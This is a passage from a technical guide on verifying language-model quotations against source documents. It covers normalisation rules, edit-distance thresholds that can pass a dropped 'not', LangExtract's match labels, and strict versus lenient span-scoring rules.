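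Their results also offer a rough test of whether looser rules accept invented quotations. They trained a small model, CLeAR-4B, on their data and had it answer questions with and without the statute in front of it. With the statute, 68.9% of its quotations matched exactly or differed only in spacing, and the looser tiers raised the share to 80.2%. Without the statute, when the model could only quote from memory, the looser tiers raised the share from 15.8% to 16.8%. The much larger gain with the statute suggests that the looser tiers mostly accept genuine quotations. The comparison is a weaker test of whether they accept small changes of meaning, since a statute quoted from memory probably differs from the original by more than a word or two.

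### What each relaxation could hide

A relaxation is dangerous if it makes two texts with different meanings look the same. For each relaxation, the table shows a harmless difference that it accepts and a change in meaning that it could hide. All the examples are invented.

| Relaxation | Harmless difference | Change it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore case | Adults / adults | the Company (a party to the contract) / the company (any company) |
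| Turn special characters into plain ones | ﬁrst / first | 10⁵ / 105 |
| Make dashes uniform | 5–10 / 5-10 | Very little, as long as a dash remains |
| Remove list bullets | - Aspirin / Aspirin | −2.5 at the start of a line / 2.5 |
| Remove quotation marks | the "Effective Date" / the Effective Date | the "cure" / the cure |
| Join words split at line ends | require-ment / requirement | re-sign / resign |
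| Remove all spaces | requ irement / requirement | not able / notable |
| Allow an ellipsis | A long list, shortened | should not take / should … take |

The result in the second row depends on which standard form the program converts Unicode text to. Canonical normalisation leaves the raised 5 alone, but compatibility normalisation, which is stronger, turns it into an ordinary 5, so 10⁵ becomes 105. Liu, Yang and colleagues use compatibility normalisation, which helps with damaged PDF text but needs care in a field that uses many exponents.

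Making dashes uniform preserves minus signs, because "−2.5" becomes "-2.5", which still differs from "2.5". Rules that delete dashes can lose the sign, for example when a program that removes list bullets mistakes a minus sign at the start of a line for a bullet.

Even an exact search can miss a minus sign dropped from the start of a quotation, because "2.5 or lower" occurs inside "−2.5 or lower". Similarly, "5 mg daily" occurs inside "15 mg daily", and "able to consent" inside "unable to consent". To prevent this, the program can check the characters on either side of a match and reject it if it begins or ends inside a word or number, counting minus signs and decimal points as part of the number. This check doesn't help when a model leaves out whole words at the edge, as in quoting "take aspirin daily" from "should not take aspirin daily", because the quotation is verbatim and only the surrounding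 sentence shows the problem.

Ellipses carry the greatest risk. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Patients with ulcers should not take aspirin daily", and a model quotes it as "Patients with ulcers should … take aspirin daily". The fragments have 27 and 18 characters and appear in the source in the right order, so the quotation passes the three-tier rule even though it reverses the advice.

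Ignoring short fragments leaves a second gap. Suppose the guideline says that patients with angina "should, unless allergic, take aspirin daily". A model could write "Patients with angina should … not … take aspirin daily". The program ignores "not", which has only three characters, and finds the other two fragments, so the quotation passes despite the invented word.

A stricter program would require every fragment, however short, to appear in the source between the fragments that come before and after it in the quotation. It could also limit the length of an omission and flag any that contains "not", "unless" or "except". The simplest protection is to show the reader the omitted words. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, no model had more than 7.3% of its quotations accepted because of the ellipsis rule, and most had almost none, so a person could check each of those cases.

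### Why short quotations prove little

A short phrase may occur in a document even if the model did not copy it from there. If a phrase occurs on average once in every *M* words of similar writing, the chance that a document of *N* words contains it by coincidence is about 1 − e^(−*N*/*M*). In a 20,000-word contract, the chance is 98% for a stock phrase such as "in accordance with" if it occurs once in 5,000 words. For a distinctive clause that would occur once in 100 million words, it is 0.02%. A match is therefore strong evidence that the model copied the clause, but almost no evidence that it copied the stock phrase.

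Some checkers set a minimum length. Eve's *Quote Verification*, a help page for a legal AI product, explains that the software does not check quotations of fewer than 20 characters because they might match several documents and places. A minimum like this leaves "5 mg" unchecked, although the dose may be the most important fact in the answer. The program should report such quotations as unchecked so that nobody assumes they passed.

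The right minimum length also depends on the language. Chinese fits far more meaning into each character than English does, and Wang's Chinese quotations average 17 characters, so a minimum of 20 characters would exclude many specific quotations. Asking the model for whole sentences avoids most of the problem.

### Passages that occur more than once

An exact search can find the quoted words in a different passage from the one the model relied on. Suppose a contract requires "thirty days' written notice" for a rent increase and, in a later clause, for termination. A model quotes those words to support an answer about termination, but most search functions return the first match, so the program highlights the clause on rent. The reader may conclude that the model misread the contract. A well-designed program looks for every match and records how many there are.

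The pattern lookup by Semin and colleagues isolates this problem because the same words recur and only some occurrences are correct. Also asking Llama-3.3-70B for an occurrence number (1 for the first match, 2 for the second) raised its F1 from 48.5 to 86.5.

The number made almost no difference on names, where most spans are unique. The same model's score fell by 0.1 points. The number also depends on the model's ability to count, and mentions of "the Receiving Party" in a long contract are much harder to count than mentions in the short lookup texts.

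Other remedies avoid counting:

- The model can quote more words, until the passage is unique. Each extra word is another chance of a copying error.
- The model can give the words just before and after the quotation, which the program uses only to choose between matches. Semin and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.
- The model can name the section, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues. This also catches genuine words attributed to the wrong section, though a phrase may still occur twice within one section.

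A program can confirm a quotation's location only if the source text records it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a GPT-5 agent that checked two phrases attributed to pages 608–09 of a US Supreme Court decision. The agent found both phrases in the free database CourtListener, but the text had no page numbers, so it left the page reference unconfirmed. Across their test, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of quotations in which they had swapped a word or two for synonyms, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

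### What to do after a failed search

A failed search means the words do not occur in the searched text in any form the matching rules accept. The model may have invented them, or an error in the pipeline may have caused the mismatch. If most failures come from a few documents, the conversion of those documents is the first thing to check.

The simplest response to a failed check is to reject the quotation along with the claim it was meant to support. Xu and colleagues remove a question from their dataset if any of its citations fails. Wang's filter rejected 1,025,226 facts, about 15% of those the model proposed. Rejection works well for large datasets, where a missing entry matters little, but less well for a doctor's question, because the doctor still needs an answer.

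A system can also keep the item and weaken its conclusion. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that assesses whether a research paper's ideas are new. If the model judges that an earlier paper can refute a claim of novelty, but the system cannot verify the quoted evidence, the system changes the judgement to "cannot refute". This protects researchers from accusations based on invented quotations. It also biases the result, because when the model miscopies a quotation from an earlier paper that does refute the claim, the new paper looks more original than it is.

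When a quotation fails the search, a retry has to change something, because a model at temperature zero repeats its mistake if given the same input. The second prompt can include the failed quotation, the relevant section, and instructions to return either an exact copy or a statement that no such passage exists. Because the new quotation must match the source, the model may choose a real but irrelevant sentence, so the system has to check again whether the quotation supports the claim. The system should stop retrying after a few attempts.

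A program can replace the model's quotation with the source sentence it probably came from, instead of asking the model again. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that first looks for an identical sentence after normalisation. If there is none, it looks for a source sentence that contains the model's sentence or is contained in it, and if that fails too, it compares the words the sentences share. If the model's sentence contains the source sentence, the model may have added words of its own, so the match is safe only if the reader sees the source sentence instead of the model's version.

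When an error would have serious consequences, a person should check any quotation that the search fails to find. Eve marks exact matches green and similar passages yellow, and tells users to check any other quotation against the document themselves. Manual checking works only if somebody has time to do it. Wang put 428,668 facts about toxicity, physical hazards and trade in protected species at the front of a review queue, even though their quotations had passed the filter. When Wang described the data, none of the 5.5 million facts had been reviewed, but the public could already look them up, with a warning attached.

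## Approximate matching and the errors it lets through

When an exact search fails, a program can look for the passage most similar to the quotation and accept the quotation if the two are similar enough. This method, approximate matching, recovers many quotations that normalisation misses, such as those in which the model modernised an old spelling. It also accepts some quotations that reverse the meaning of their source, because the usual similarity measures count only how much text changed.

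### Edit distance and similarity

Most approximate matching builds on edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one string into another. Turning "try" into "tried" requires replacing "y" with "i" and inserting "e" and "d", so the distance is 3 in either direction.

A program finds this number by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the part of one word up to that row and the part of the other word up to that column.

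| | (start) | t | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell above and to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole words.

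Three edits are a lot in one word and very few in a paragraph, so programs usually convert the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) uses this formula in a system that marks false passages in chatbots' answers. An error lowers the score less when more correct text surrounds it. On their own, "try" and "tried" differ by three edits and have a similarity of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If a quotation changes "the pharmacist has try requesting it" in the patient's message to "the pharmacist has tried requesting it", the same three edits are spread over 38 characters, and the similarity is 1 − 3/38 = 0.92.

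A program can also count edits by whole words instead of characters, so "try" and "tried" differ by one edit. Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, measure distance this way when a model fails to copy a passage exactly.

### Finding the best match in a long document

A 200-character quotation is at least 49,800 edits away from a 50,000-character contract, even if it was copied exactly, so the program has to find the stretch of the contract that fits best. It can use the same grid, with the quotation down the side, the contract across the top, and the top row filled with zeros. A match can then start anywhere in the contract without adding edits, and the best match ends at the column with the smallest number in the bottom row. This grid has about ten million cells, which is manageable for one quotation but slow for millions.

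It takes less computation to cut the document into overlapping windows and compare the quotation with each. *ChemQuests* (2025), a set of questions and answers drawn from chemistry papers, used windows of 400 characters that began 100 characters apart. Any passage of up to 300 characters therefore fits inside at least one window, but a longer one may not. *ChemQuests* tried an exact search first and accepted an approximate match if the similarity exceeded 80%.

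Local alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA, finds the part of the quotation and the part of the document that match each other best. It adds points for matching characters, subtracts points for differences, and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative. This is useful when a model has added words to a genuine sentence. Suppose a guideline contains "The drug should not be given to children under twelve." and the model adds "without a specialist's approval" before the full stop. Local alignment matches the first 53 characters of the quotation and ignores the other 33. The program must therefore report how much of the quotation it matched, here 62%, or the invented exception will seem to have a source.

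Other programs search for shared words. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, checks quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. One changed word can break up to four fragments, so if the program requires every fragment to match, this search is more sensitive to small changes than edit distance. If the program requires only one match, most of the quotation goes unchecked.

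*OpenNovelty*, a system that assesses whether research papers are new, checks quotations with a formula that can pass a mostly invented quotation. It divides a quotation into pieces called anchors, each at least 20 characters long, and counts an anchor as a hit if at least 60% of its words match the source. The confidence score is 0.7*c* + 0.3*h*, where *c* is the average share of matching words among the hits and *h* is the share of anchors that are hits. A quotation passes if its score exceeds 0.6. When more than 300 words separate two consecutive hits, the program halves the score to at most 0.5, so it rejects quotations spliced from distant passages. But because *c* leaves out the anchors that failed, a quotation with one perfectly copied anchor and nine invented ones scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 and passes.

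For large collections, a program can first use a fast word search to pick out a few candidate passages, then compare them with the quotation using a slower method. The slower method can be edit distance, or it can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Quote Verification Approach*, the documentation of a tool for qualitative research, describes a design that uses embeddings. The first stage uses BM25, a search formula that gives more weight to rare words, and the second compares the embeddings of the quotation and the best-matching window of source text. If both scores are high, the method treats the quotation as verbatim. A low BM25 score with a high embedding score suggests a paraphrase, and two low scores suggest an invention. According to the guide, the method cannot definitively tell paraphrases from inventions, so it recommends that users review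 uncertain matches by hand.

Embeddings help find a paraphrased passage, but they are a poor test of whether a quotation is verbatim. Two sentences on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if only one of them contains "not".

### Thresholds in published systems

Researchers have chosen quite different thresholds, partly because they were matching different things. In *PersianAnonymizer*, Shalchian, Amiri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) had language models mark names, phone numbers and other personal details in Persian customer messages. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025) has models extract the names of news sources and compares them with a list of correct answers.

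| System | Match it accepts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hiltmann and colleagues | One error per five characters | The model corrects apparent mistakes and changes hyphenation in a historical text |
| Hikal and colleagues | Similarity of at least 0.9 | The model changes capitals, adds spaces or cuts words short |
| Shalchian and colleagues | Similarity of at least 0.6 | Some of the model's phrases do not occur verbatim in the message |
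| *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* | Similarity of 0.8 | Balance between accuracy and tolerance of small variations |
| *ChemQuests* | Similarity above 0.8 | Described only as an empirical threshold |
| Amar and colleagues | Distance of at most 15% of the length, and at most ten words | Looser limits brought little or no benefit |

Most of these reasons justify some tolerance, but not a limit of 0.9 rather than 0.8. The exception is Amar and colleagues, who tested looser limits. Hikal and colleagues report no similar test for their 0.9 limit, though they did test another threshold in the same system, the probability at which a passage counts as false. They chose 0.7 because 0.5 flagged too many passages and 0.8 missed some that people had marked.

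The numbers are also hard to compare because they come from different formulas. Hikal and colleagues call their measure a "partial ratio", which usually means comparing the shorter string with the best-matching part of the longer one. That method would give "take aspirin daily" a perfect match with "should not take aspirin daily", but the formula they print uses the full length of both strings and gives a similarity of 0.62.

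A low threshold can work well if exact matching handles most cases. Shalchian and colleagues used approximate matching for fewer than 5% of the details their models marked. Exact and approximate matching together located more than 99% of the details, and the rest were mostly stray fragments of English or Chinese that the models had produced. These figures count every match the program found, including any wrong ones. For example, the surnames "Asadi" and "Azari" have a similarity of exactly 0.6 when written in Latin letters. A few such mistakes may do little harm in data for training software to hide personal details.

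Hiltmann and colleagues report no errors in locating the marked passages. Their rule allows three errors in a 15-character place name and none in a name of fewer than five characters. The result fits their material, because few other strings on a page of a travel guide are that close to the name of a particular museum. It may not hold for a sentence from a medical guideline, because the rule allows more errors in longer text.

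### The missing "not"

Suppose a model quotes the guideline's sentence about the drug without the word "not":

`The drug should not be given to children under twelve.`

`The drug should be given to children under twelve.`

The source has 54 characters. Deleting "not" and one space takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/54 = 0.926, which passes a threshold of 0.9. The quotation also passes the rule of one error per five characters, which allows ten errors in a quotation of 50 characters. It still passes if errors are counted in words, because one missing word out of ten is within the 15% limit used by Amar and colleagues.

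Harmless changes to the same sentence can score lower.

| Change in the quotation | Edits | Similarity | Passes 0.9? | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" missing | 4 | 0.926 | Yes | Reversed |
| "twelve" becomes "twenty" | 3 | 0.944 | Yes | Wrong age |
| "under" becomes "over" | 3 | 0.944 | Yes | Wrong group |
| "twelve" becomes "12" | 6 | 0.889 | No | None |
| "given" becomes "administered" | 10 | 0.836 | No | None |

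A threshold of 0.9 accepts the three dangerous quotations and rejects the two harmless ones. No other threshold would accept the harmless quotations and reject the dangerous ones, because every dangerous change in the table scores higher than every harmless one. The rule that allows one error per five characters accepts all five quotations.

Raising the threshold helps only with short quotations. Dropping a "not" and the space beside it takes four edits whatever the length, so the altered quotation passes a threshold *t* if the source passage has at least 4 / (1 − *t*) characters. That is 40 characters for a threshold of 0.9, 80 for 0.95 and 400 for 0.99. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, gemini-3.8-flash's quotations averaged 194 characters. Dropping a "not" from a passage of that length gives a similarity of 0.979.

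Legal quotations have the same problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson used synonym swaps in their test. In one example, "violations" becomes "infringement" in a 176-character sentence, which gives a similarity of about 0.94. A court may treat the two words differently, even though they mean nearly the same in ordinary speech, and a lawyer who quotes the wrong one has misquoted the judge.

### How LangExtract labels inexact matches

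LangExtract is Google's open-source library for extracting information from documents with language models. According to Google's *Introducing LangExtract*, it maps every extracted item to its exact character offsets in the source text, which it finds by matching.

LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to a version of the library for the programming language Elixir, explains the matching rules, which mirror those of Google's version 1.6.0. The program first looks for the extracted words as an unbroken sequence, ignoring case. If the words occur several times, it tries to match repeated mentions to successive occurrences, so that the second "Ahab" in the model's output points to the second "Ahab" in the text. Every item then receives one of four labels:

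- *Exact*: the source contains all the words in an unbroken sequence.
- *Lesser*: the source contains only the opening words in an unbroken sequence, and the span covers just those words. This often happens when the model has joined two separate passages or added words of its own.
- *Fuzzy*: enough of the words occur in the right order, possibly with others between them.
- *Not found*: no passage meets the conditions, and the item gets no offsets.

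For a fuzzy match, the program looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, called the longest common subsequence. By default, this subsequence must include at least 75% of the extracted words and make up at least a third of the words in the matched passage. The second condition keeps the program from collecting common words across a whole page, but it still allows nine matching words to be spread over a 27-word passage.

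By these rules, the program should label the quotation with the missing "not" a lesser match, because it tries the opening words before it tries a fuzzy match, and the two sentences agree only through "The drug should". The highlight stops there, so a reader who notices where it ends will see that the next word is "not". If the user has turned off lesser matches, the quotation counts as a fuzzy match, because all nine of its words occur in order within a ten-word passage. The highlight then covers the whole sentence, and only the label shows that something differs.

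The labels are helpful because they separate inexact matches from exact ones, but a program can easily discard that information. LangExtract's README suggests removing every item that has no position in the source. That filter removes invented text that the program could not place, but keeps lesser and fuzzy matches as well as exact ones. The Elixir guide advises users who need verbatim text to compare it with the source again.

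### Locating a passage and certifying a quotation

Approximate matching is a good way to find the passage a quotation came from. It finds the right passage for the sentence about the drug, even though "not" is missing. But locating the passage does not prove that the quotation is accurate. Certifying a quotation requires confirming that the source contains its words.

Some tasks require locating a passage but don't require the two texts to be identical. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), models have to find when a speaker said a given passage in a recording. The written record may differ from the transcript because of speech-recognition errors or later editing, so an exact search would often fail. A hybrid method with approximate matching greatly improved the results.

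Zhang and colleagues use no similarity threshold for certification, so a quotation that drops a "not" without an ellipsis fails their three-tier rule. A program can still run an approximate search after such a failure, provided it treats the result as a suggestion and replaces the model's words with the source's own, as Amar and colleagues do. The reader of the guideline would then see "should not be given".

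Replacing the quotation with the source text corrects the quotation but leaves the model's answer unchanged. If the answer recommends the drug for a ten-year-old, the corrected quotation now contradicts it. The system therefore has to check the answer against the corrected quotation, and it should record that the original quotation did not match the source.

Showing the differences between a quotation and its source also lets a reader see the problem. Calculating edit distance can provide these differences, because it finds the steps that turn one text into the other. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, use edit distance to find false statements in chatbots' answers. A reasoning model corrects an answer with as few changes as possible, and a program marks the words that the correction deleted or replaced.

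A quotation checker also has to mark words missing from the quotation. If a quotation omits "not", a display that marks only extra or changed words will show no error. The clearest display gives the source sentence with the missing word highlighted: "The drug should **not** be given to children under twelve."

### Checking negations, numbers and names

When reviewers have thousands of inexact matches to check, a program can put the most dangerous differences first by comparing the negations, numbers and names in each quotation with those in the matched passage. It can detect negations by looking for words such as "not", "never", "without" and "unless". The sentence about the drug contains one of these words and the faulty quotation contains none, so the program flags the quotation however similar the two are.

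Such a list misses the change from "unable" to "able" if it contains only whole words. Counting also fails when words swap places, because "Give aspirin, not ibuprofen" and "Give ibuprofen, not aspirin" contain the same negation and drug names. The program therefore also has to compare word order.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) uses a program to check whether facts survive when tools reword AI-written text to make it look human. The program compares numbers and dates by value, so that $1.9 billion equals 1,900 million, and checks whether names and quoted phrases are preserved. In 40 pairs of texts, it flagged 31 changes, and a reviewer judged 26 of those flags correct. The reviewer also found two changed items that the program had failed to extract, so it caught 26 of 28. These are good results for a simple program, but the sample is small and the reviewer was the AI assistant that had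 written the program. The program also ignores the loss of a hedge such as "nearly", which would matter in a quotation.

A language model can judge differences that no list covers, but it may overlook a small change in a long passage. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), "often mistake" became "always mistake". A DeepSeek model rejected the new version when that was the only change. When the change was part of a broader rewrite, the model identified it but classed it as minor and approved the text. Given a checklist, it rejected the rewrite. It may therefore be better to give the model each difference separately than to ask whether two passages mean the same, though one example is weak evidence.

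Where an error could do serious harm, a list of permitted differences is safer than a list of dangerous ones. The program might allow differences in hyphenation and known spelling variants, and send everything else to a person. Reviewing an unforeseen change takes some time, but a list of dangerous differences would let it through unchecked.

### Setting a threshold from labelled errors

To choose a threshold based on evidence, developers first collect quotations that failed the exact and normalised searches and pair each with its closest passage. Reviewers then label whether the program found the right passage, which matters for locating a quotation, and whether the difference is harmless, which matters for certifying it. The two uses need separate thresholds because a pair can pass the first test and fail the second, as in the example of the missing "not".

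In the invented example below, reviewers label 200 pairs for the second question and find 140 harmless differences and 60 harmful ones. In the last column, accepting a harmful quotation counts as 20 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

| Threshold | Harmless rejected | Harmful accepted | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 41 | 43 | 822 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 24 | 38 | 494 |
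| 0.95 | 42 | 11 | 53 | 262 |
| 0.99 | 110 | 2 | 112 | 150 |
| Accept none | 140 | 0 | 140 | 140 |

A threshold of 0.90 produces the fewest errors. But if accepting a harmful quotation is 20 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the best policy is to accept no inexact match automatically. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is, which a similarity score doesn't measure. A weight of 20 might suit a medical guideline. A historian who wants to find every mention of a restaurant would probably consider it worse to reject a harmless quotation.

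Dangerous changes may be too rare in ordinary output to provide enough examples. Developers can add some by removing a negation from a genuine quotation, changing a number, or swapping in synonyms as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson did. The proportions in such a set are artificial, so developers can use it to learn which changes get through but not how often they occur.

Developers should test a threshold on pairs they did not use to set it, and review both the accepted and the rejected quotations. The *ChemQuests* researchers kept 952 of 1,550 question–answer pairs, checked a random tenth of those, and estimated that more than 95% were accurate. That check cannot show how many of the other 598 pairs were genuine. Even if all of the roughly 95 sampled pairs had been correct, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than 1%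 of accepted quotations are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 300 at random and find no errors.

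## Strict and lenient scoring against human-marked spans

Once a search has found a quotation in the source text, researchers can compare it with the gold spans, the passages that people marked as evidence. A model often quotes the right clause with a few words too many or too few, so researchers need a rule for scoring near misses. Strict matching gives credit only if the quotation starts and ends where the gold span does. Lenient matching gives full or partial credit for an overlap.

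### Why people disagree about boundaries

For *The Medical Scribe* (Shafran, Du and colleagues, 2020), annotators marked medicines, symptoms and conditions in transcripts of doctors' appointments. They were inconsistent about small words, so they might mark "pain medication" in one place and "the pain medication" in another. In one of the paper's examples, three annotators label the phrase "the pain medication". One marks "the pain", another "pain medication", and the third only "medication". All three noticed the drug, but no two spans are the same, so strict matching would put their agreement at zero.

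Shafran and colleagues combine the three annotations into one gold span by deciding which words belong to the drug separately from where the span begins, which gives "pain medication". They separate the two decisions because each annotation marks a word as beginning a span, continuing one or lying outside, and a single vote on these marks leaves out "the" and ends in a three-way tie for both "pain" and "medication".

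The gold data for *Med7* (2020), a system that extracts medication details from health records, contain both "for 3 weeks" and "3 weeks" as durations. More than half of the 967 durations start with "for". A model that always left out "for" would fail on most of the durations under strict matching, even if it found every one.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a dataset of customer-service texts in six languages, in which two annotators had independently marked personal details. Scoring one annotator's labels against the other's gave a strict F1 of 79.6, ranging from 71.7 in Arabic to 87.8 in Chinese. When both annotators chose the same boundaries, they also chose the same label at least 95.6% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that most disagreements concern boundaries, such as whether a name includes "Dr." or a phone number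 includes the country code. However, their scoring treats a shifted boundary like a missed span, so it cannot show how many disagreements were of each kind.

People marking the evidence for an answer have even more choice about how much text to include than when they mark a name or a phone number. In *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), Recski, Tóth and colleagues marked the passages in research papers that best answer a search query. For one query, they reduced a 4,700-character description of an algorithm to a single sentence of 92 characters, but kept 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another paper's introduction. Other careful readers could easily have kept more of the description or less of the introduction.

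### The rules as formulas

Let *p* be the length of the predicted span, *g* the length of the gold span and *o* the length of their overlap. Precision is *o*/*p* and recall is *o*/*g*.

| Rule | Score for one prediction and one gold span |
|---|---|
| Exact boundaries | 1 if start and end both agree, otherwise 0 |
| Any overlap | 1 if *o* is at least 1, otherwise 0 |
| F1 | 2*o* / (*p* + *g*) |
| Intersection over union | *o* / (*p* + *g* − *o*) |
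| Overlap coefficient | *o* / (the smaller of *p* and *g*) |
| Containment or Jaccard 0.6 | 1 if all the words of one span occur in the other, or if the two share at least 60% of their distinct words, otherwise 0 |

The F1 formula gives character-overlap F1 when lengths are measured in characters and token F1 when they are measured in words, since "token" in scoring usually means a word. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than F1 but ranks predictions for the same gold span in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For example, an IoU of 0.6 corresponds to an F1 of 0.75.

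The most lenient rule gives full credit for any overlap, even one shared character. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models that look for translation errors, uses this rule for its main score. It also tests a version that gives a credit of *o*/*p* for precision and *o*/*g* for recall, where *o* is the length of the overlap, *p* is the length of the model's span, and *g* is the length of the human-marked span.

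Two spans can have a high overlap coefficient even if their lengths differ greatly. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts a match if the coefficient is at least 0.8. In its example, a person marked characters 811 to 870 and a candidate span covers 805 to 844. They share 34 characters, which is 85% of the shorter span (a coefficient of 0.85), so they match even though their IoU is only 0.52.

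*HiMATE* (2025) instead requires the shared words to make up a minimum share of both spans, which prevents a very long prediction from matching a short gold span. It compares "go back to the lab" with "back to the lab tomorrow". Each has five words and they share four, so the pair passes a threshold of 50%. (*HiMATE* miscounts the words and reports 75% and 60% instead of 80% for both, but the verdict is the same.)

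The last rule in the table comes from work on patients' messages. In *PVminerLLM*, Fodeh and colleagues write that a quotation can match under "any of the following conditions", but they print only one, a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6. Jaccard similarity is IoU calculated on the sets of distinct words in two texts. *STaR-DRO* (2026) prints the full rule for scoring evidence, including containment in either direction. The same group, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, also give the full formula, which they use to pair predicted and gold records before looking for confused labels:

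match if Tok(*G*) ⊆ Tok(*P*), or Tok(*P*) ⊆ Tok(*G*), or |Tok(*P*) ∩ Tok(*G*)| / |Tok(*P*) ∪ Tok(*G*)| ≥ 0.6

Here *P* is the predicted span, *G* is the gold span, and Tok is the set of words in a span. Because the rule compares sets, it ignores word order and where the words appear in the message.

### One message under every rule

Suppose a patient writes: "I stopped taking the pills because I could not afford them." An annotator looking for financial problems marks "could not afford them". Three models return different quotations:

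- (a) "because I could not afford them"
- (b) the whole sentence
- (c) "could not afford them anymore"

The gold span has four words and 21 characters. Quotation (a) has six words and 31 characters, and (b) has 11 words and 59 characters. Quotation (c) has no position, because the patient did not write "anymore".

| Rule | What it compares | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact boundaries | Positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
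| Any overlap | Positions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Character-overlap F1 | Positions | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0 |
| IoU in characters | Positions | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Token F1 | Words | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| At least half of both spans | Words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard 0.6 alone | Words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Containment or Jaccard 0.6 | Words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the scoring rule. Its Jaccard similarity with the gold span is 0.4, since four of its ten distinct words are in the gold span ("I" occurs twice), so it counts as an error under the condition printed in *PVminerLLM*. Under the full rule it is a complete match, because it contains all the words of the gold span.

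Token F1 ranks (c) highest, although it is the only one of the three that misquotes the patient. A more harmful misquotation, "could afford them", has a token F1 of 0.86, still above the 0.80 for (a), and it passes the containment rule because all three words occur in the gold span. A program that compares strings without searching the source text can therefore score a quotation that is missing from the source higher than a genuine one. It has to check first that the quotation appears in the source, and give no credit for agreement if it doesn't.

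Comparing positions prevents this only if the program finds the positions by an exact or carefully normalised search. Under its matching rules, LangExtract would label (c) a lesser match and assign it the span of its opening words, "could not afford them". That span has exactly the gold boundaries, so even strict matching would give (c) full marks. A scoring program therefore has to keep the result of the existence check along with the offsets.

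A string also does not show which occurrence a model selected. *Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (Ding, Yankoski and Weninger, 2024) gives an example in which "Tim Cook" appears in two sentences and the gold span is in the first. A model that selects the second is wrong if the scorer compares positions, but right under the string comparison common in question answering.

### Where the names of the rules come from

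Many of these rules go back to the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from the late 1980s to compare systems that extract facts from texts. The fifth conference, MUC-5, sorted results into correct, incorrect, partial (the answer overlaps the right one), spurious (there is nothing to find) and missing. *An Emergency Medical Services Clinical Audit System driven by Named Entity Recognition* (2020) still applies these categories to ambulance records.

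MUC-6 gave separate credit for the type of a name, such as person or organisation, and for its boundaries. ACE, a later programme, used a more elaborate scoring system. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (2018), ACE scores were comparable only when everyone used the same parameters, and such complex methods fell out of use because they were unintuitive and made errors hard to analyse. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition from Deep Learning* (2019) describes the simpler rule used in the CoNLL competitions of 2002 and 2003, which required the exact words and the right type.

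SemEval-2013, one of a series of language-processing competitions, included a task on finding drug names, scored in four ways. The table shows how each scoring method treats two common errors.

| SemEval-2013 scheme | Overlapping boundaries, right type | Exact boundaries, wrong type |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Exact | Incorrect | Correct |
| Partial | Half credit | Correct |
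| Type | Correct | Incorrect |

Several of these scores calculate precision as (correct + α × partial) / predicted and recall as (correct + α × partial) / gold, where α is the credit given for a partial match. *Med7* sets α to 0 for its strict score and to 1 for its lenient score. *ProgGen* (2024) sets it to 0.5 but requires the right type, which the partial scheme of SemEval-2013 does not.

Researchers have since used the word "relaxed" for quite different rules:

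| Source | Meaning of "relaxed" |
|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Any overlap with a gold span of the same type |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Exactly the same boundaries, with the type ignored |
| Shafran and colleagues | The average share of correctly labelled words |
| Fodeh and colleagues | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6 |

If the human-marked span is "pain medication" and the predicted span is "the pain medication", Kulshreshtha and colleagues' relaxed score would reject the prediction, while Ding and colleagues' would accept it. Shafran and colleagues calculate recall by averaging the share of correctly labelled words in each human-marked span, and precision by doing the same with the predicted spans. "Strict" and "lenient" can also describe verdicts on whether a quotation supports a claim, regardless of its boundaries.

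### Pairing quotations with gold spans

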